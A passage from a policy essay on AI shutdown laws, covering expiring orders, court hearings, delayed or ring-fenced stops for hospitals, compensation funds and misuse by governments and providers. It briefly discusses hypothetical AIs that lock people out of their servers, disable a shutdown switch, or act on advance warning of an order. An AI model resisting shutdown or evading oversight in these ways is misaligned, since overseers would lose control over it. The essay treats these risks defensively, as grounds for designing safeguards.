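Under the next clause, an order could last seven days before a court had to approve it. The last sentence creates the record that the current bills lack, so an official can look up which hospitals and dispatch centres an order would affect.

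Operators can prepare before a law is passed. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organisations to plan for shutdowns that could disrupt their daily work. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises technology chiefs to consider such interventions in their supplier contracts now. For example, a dispatch centre could negotiate a right to immediate warning of a shutdown and access to an earlier version of the model.

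*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests regular "fire drills", such as switching off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. A drill on that scale could reveal, for example, that hundreds of operators plan to switch to the same second supplier, a problem that separate drills would miss. But five minutes is too short to test a fallback that may fail only after several hours.

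The cost of this clause is a serious objection. The dispatch centre saved about $2.8 million a year by cutting each shift from 20 call-takers to 12, at $40 an hour per call-taker. Keeping the six extra people it needs for urgent calls would cost $2.1 million, or three-quarters of that saving. Some operators would decide the AI was no longer worth buying, even if on an ordinary day it served callers better than people do.

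But the centre saved that $2.1 million only by moving a risk onto its callers, who had no say in the decision. Regulators could lower the cost by letting neighbouring centres share relief staff, as long as the centres didn't all rely on the same AI. A government could also pay for the fallback at a small rural hospital that would otherwise have to give up a useful system.

### Make orders expire

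> A shutdown order must state the danger, the evidence, the systems it covers and the conditions for restarting them. It expires after seven days unless a court extends it, for up to 30 days at a time. The provider and any essential service that the order affects are entitled to a court hearing within 48 hours of requesting one.

The June order against Anthropic applied "until further notice". Maldonado criticises the settlement that ended it because the two sides negotiated through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what satisfied the government. She writes that "the off switch is now confirmed", but the conditions for turning a model back on are not. She expects careful buyers to spread their work across several suppliers and hesitate before using the most capable American models for critical operations.

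Engineers should be able to test whether a restart condition has been met. If a model makes no errors on *n* test calls, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a ranking AI misjudges fewer than one in 1,000 calls from people with a particular accent, the provider would therefore need about 3,000 such calls without a mistake. If 2% of callers have that accent and 1,000 people call every hour, the centre would take a little over six days to record that many. It could prepare the test much faster if it had kept older recordings.

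Investigators also need the model as it was when it failed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the provider to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the data recorded about its operation. A restart clause should include the same requirement.

With a seven-day deadline, a dangerous model could return to service before investigators have finished. But the provider doesn't have to restart the model when the order ends, and the safe harbour protects it if it keeps the model off for good reason. The difficult case is when the provider wants to restart too early. The Authority then has a week to take its evidence to a judge, and it should have had most of that evidence when it issued the order.

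The court has to control extensions because an agency that renews its own orders can do so faster than courts can review them, as the US Energy Department did with the Michigan coal plant. Some evidence, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, will be too sensitive to publish, so the judge should be able to examine it in private.

### Should hospitals and utilities be exempt?

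Legislators could exempt hospitals and utilities from shutdown orders. An order against a chatbot that criminals are misusing would then leave the same model running in an intensive care unit.

However, an exemption would leave a dangerous AI running where it could do the most harm, such as in a grid control room, where it could disconnect power lines. An exemption for every critical infrastructure sector in the United States would even cover casinos.

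Two narrower arrangements would still protect patients. The first is a delayed stop, which gives an essential service a few hours to prepare before its AI is switched off. Suppose the dispatch centre has 12 call-takers and needs 90 minutes to bring in relief staff, and an immediate stop would leave 165 urgent calls unanswered in that time. A 90-minute delay is better if the AI mishandles 50 calls an hour, since that makes 75 mishandled calls, but worse if it mishandles 200 an hour, which makes 300. A delay is also risky if the AI can learn of the order and act on it.

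With a ring-fenced minimum service, the provider shuts the model down for everyone except a list of essential services, which keep using it on separate servers with only the functions they need. Something similar happened in late June, when Mythos 5 returned for vetted American institutions, roughly 100 of them according to Maldonado. But officials took two weeks to approve that list, and a hospital would need access from the first night of a shutdown.

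| Arrangement | What keeps running | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Every AI that the hospital or utility uses | The danger is elsewhere and cannot reach the service | The service's own AI is the danger |
| Delayed stop | The whole system, for a few hours | The fault does limited harm and the fallback takes time to start | The AI does more harm each hour than stopping it would, or can exploit the warning |
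| Ring-fenced service | Selected functions for listed services | Other customers are misusing the model | The fault is in the functions that the services need |

An order can include a delay or a ring fence without an exemption, since either can be the mildest effective measure. The law could require each order to state whether listed services get a delay or a ring fence and, if they get neither, why an immediate stop is necessary. Ring-fencing would not help with the AI that misjudges accents, because the AI would make the same mistakes on a separate server.

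### Who should pay for the interruption?

A safe harbour protects the provider but leaves its customers with their losses, which were $60 million in the first version of the example. Making the provider cover those losses without changing anything else would be a mistake. Stopping would then cost the provider $70 million even without penalties, while continuing would cost it $20 million, so it would keep the dangerous model running.

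In theory, the best solution is to make the provider pay for all the harm from either decision, because it would then choose what is right for society. It would stop the service if stopping would cost $70 million and continuing would cost $100 million. If customers stood to lose $200 million, stopping would cost $210 million and the provider would continue. In practice, few companies could pay $2 billion in damages, and victims would often struggle to prove that the AI had caused their losses.

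| Who pays | Effect on the decision to stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | None on the provider, but operators have a reason to prepare a fallback | Small operators may not survive the loss |
| The provider | It hesitates to stop | The dangerous model may keep running |
| The government, for every order | Officials consider the disruption, and may hesitate | Taxpayers pay for a company's faulty product |
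| The government, for unlawful orders only | Officials take more care over the evidence | Customers get nothing after a justified stop |
| A fund that all large providers pay into | Little on any one provider | Careful companies subsidise careless ones |
| Insurers | Little, if the premium doesn't rise after a stop | The policy may exclude the loss |

Insurance is the only option that doesn't need a new law, but these losses are hard to price. A headline beside Claims Journal's *Tech Paranoia Intensifies After Outages Roil Public Trust* (2026) put insurers' losses from one Microsoft outage between $100 million and $700 million. Business interruption policies also often exclude losses from government action, so an operator should check whether its policy covers a shutdown order.

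A fund is probably the best choice for essential services, because it can pay quickly and does not punish the provider that stops. If stops like the one in the example happened once every three years, the fund would need about $20 million a year. It should pay no more than an operator would have lost with a tested fallback. In the version with $200 million in losses, that limit would be $40 million, and operators that had neglected their fallback would bear the rest. The fund could reclaim its payments from a negligent provider, or from the government if a court found the order unlawful. Reclaiming payments from a provider carries the same risk as a fine for negligence, so a provider that stopped and reported promptly should repay less.

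### Could the switch cause the disaster?

In a July 2026 opinion article from the University of Florida, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen reject mandatory kill switches altogether. They imagine an AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock people out. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They would prefer lawmakers to focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

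The scenario illustrates a real weakness, because an AI that can change its passwords may also be able to disable a shutdown switch on the same servers. That is a reason to put the switch on equipment the AI cannot reach, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without one.

The CyberScoop article says a kill switch could cause a disaster, because attackers who gained control of it could shut down the AI in banks, power grids and water systems. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw that let other people exploit that access. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip endangered private messages while a kill switch affects whether a service is available.

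The amount a law would add to this danger depends on who operates the switch. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and so can an attacker who takes over the provider's controls. A law that requires the provider's staff to verify a shutdown order and carry it out themselves adds little risk. A government button connected directly to every provider would be a much more attractive target, as would a remote switch in copies that hospitals run on their own machines. The law should leave hospitals in control of shutting down those copies.

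A fallback also protects a service from a malicious shutdown, because the dispatch centre needs the same call-takers no matter who switched off its AI. The critics' preferred measures would make emergencies rarer but not eliminate them, because testing will miss some faults. Their argument is strongest against an order that covers many models at once, because operators may then have no other supplier and relief staff cannot cover every centre in the country at the same time.

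The CyberScoop article also asks why a foreign government would run American AI agents if their makers had to be able to shut them down remotely. The June order showed that Washington could cut off foreign users without a new law. A statute with published limits might reassure foreign governments somewhat, especially if it gave a foreign hospital the same right to a hearing as an American one, though they would still have to trust American officials and courts.

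### Governments and companies that misuse the law

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company that refuses its terms, or to take a model offline before an election because its output criticises officials. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where a federal judge ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. A Small Wars Journal summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein describes the June order as a working kill switch that the government used without a doctrine for when doing so is justified.

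Written reasons, early hearings and expiry dates would make such abuse harder. The law should also forbid the Authority from setting restart conditions unrelated to the danger. For example, the Authority could require a provider to repair a safeguard, but not to drop a lawsuit or accept a military contract.

These protections need someone who can check the government's technical claims. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, no Western government has built the independent, real-time audit system that enforcement would require. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits and inspections, but only to verify that a company has obeyed an order. A court would need its own experts to judge whether the danger was real. Even then, a government that invokes national security may escape close scrutiny, because judges often defer to the executive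 on such matters.

Providers could also misuse the law. Suppose a company loses $3 million a month on an old model that it has promised to keep available for another year. It would have to compensate its customers for retiring the model early, but it could avoid this by announcing that it had found a safety problem and claiming the safe harbour.

The safe harbour requires a record of reasons, which would expose some of these cases. An investigator could check whether engineers had reported the fault before the finance department proposed to retire the model, and whether the company was still selling the same model under another name. Under the draft, the provider should have to prove its good faith, because it holds the evidence, but only after the stop, so that the requirement does not delay an honest provider.

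Some cases would remain ambiguous, because an unprofitable model can also be dangerous. The law could therefore require a provider that has relied on the safe harbour for 30 days to show that it is working on a repair, or else to treat the withdrawal as permanent and make the payments in its contracts. The provider would owe these payments only if it could have repaired the model at a reasonable cost, because owing them regardless would give it a reason to restart a model that is still dangerous.
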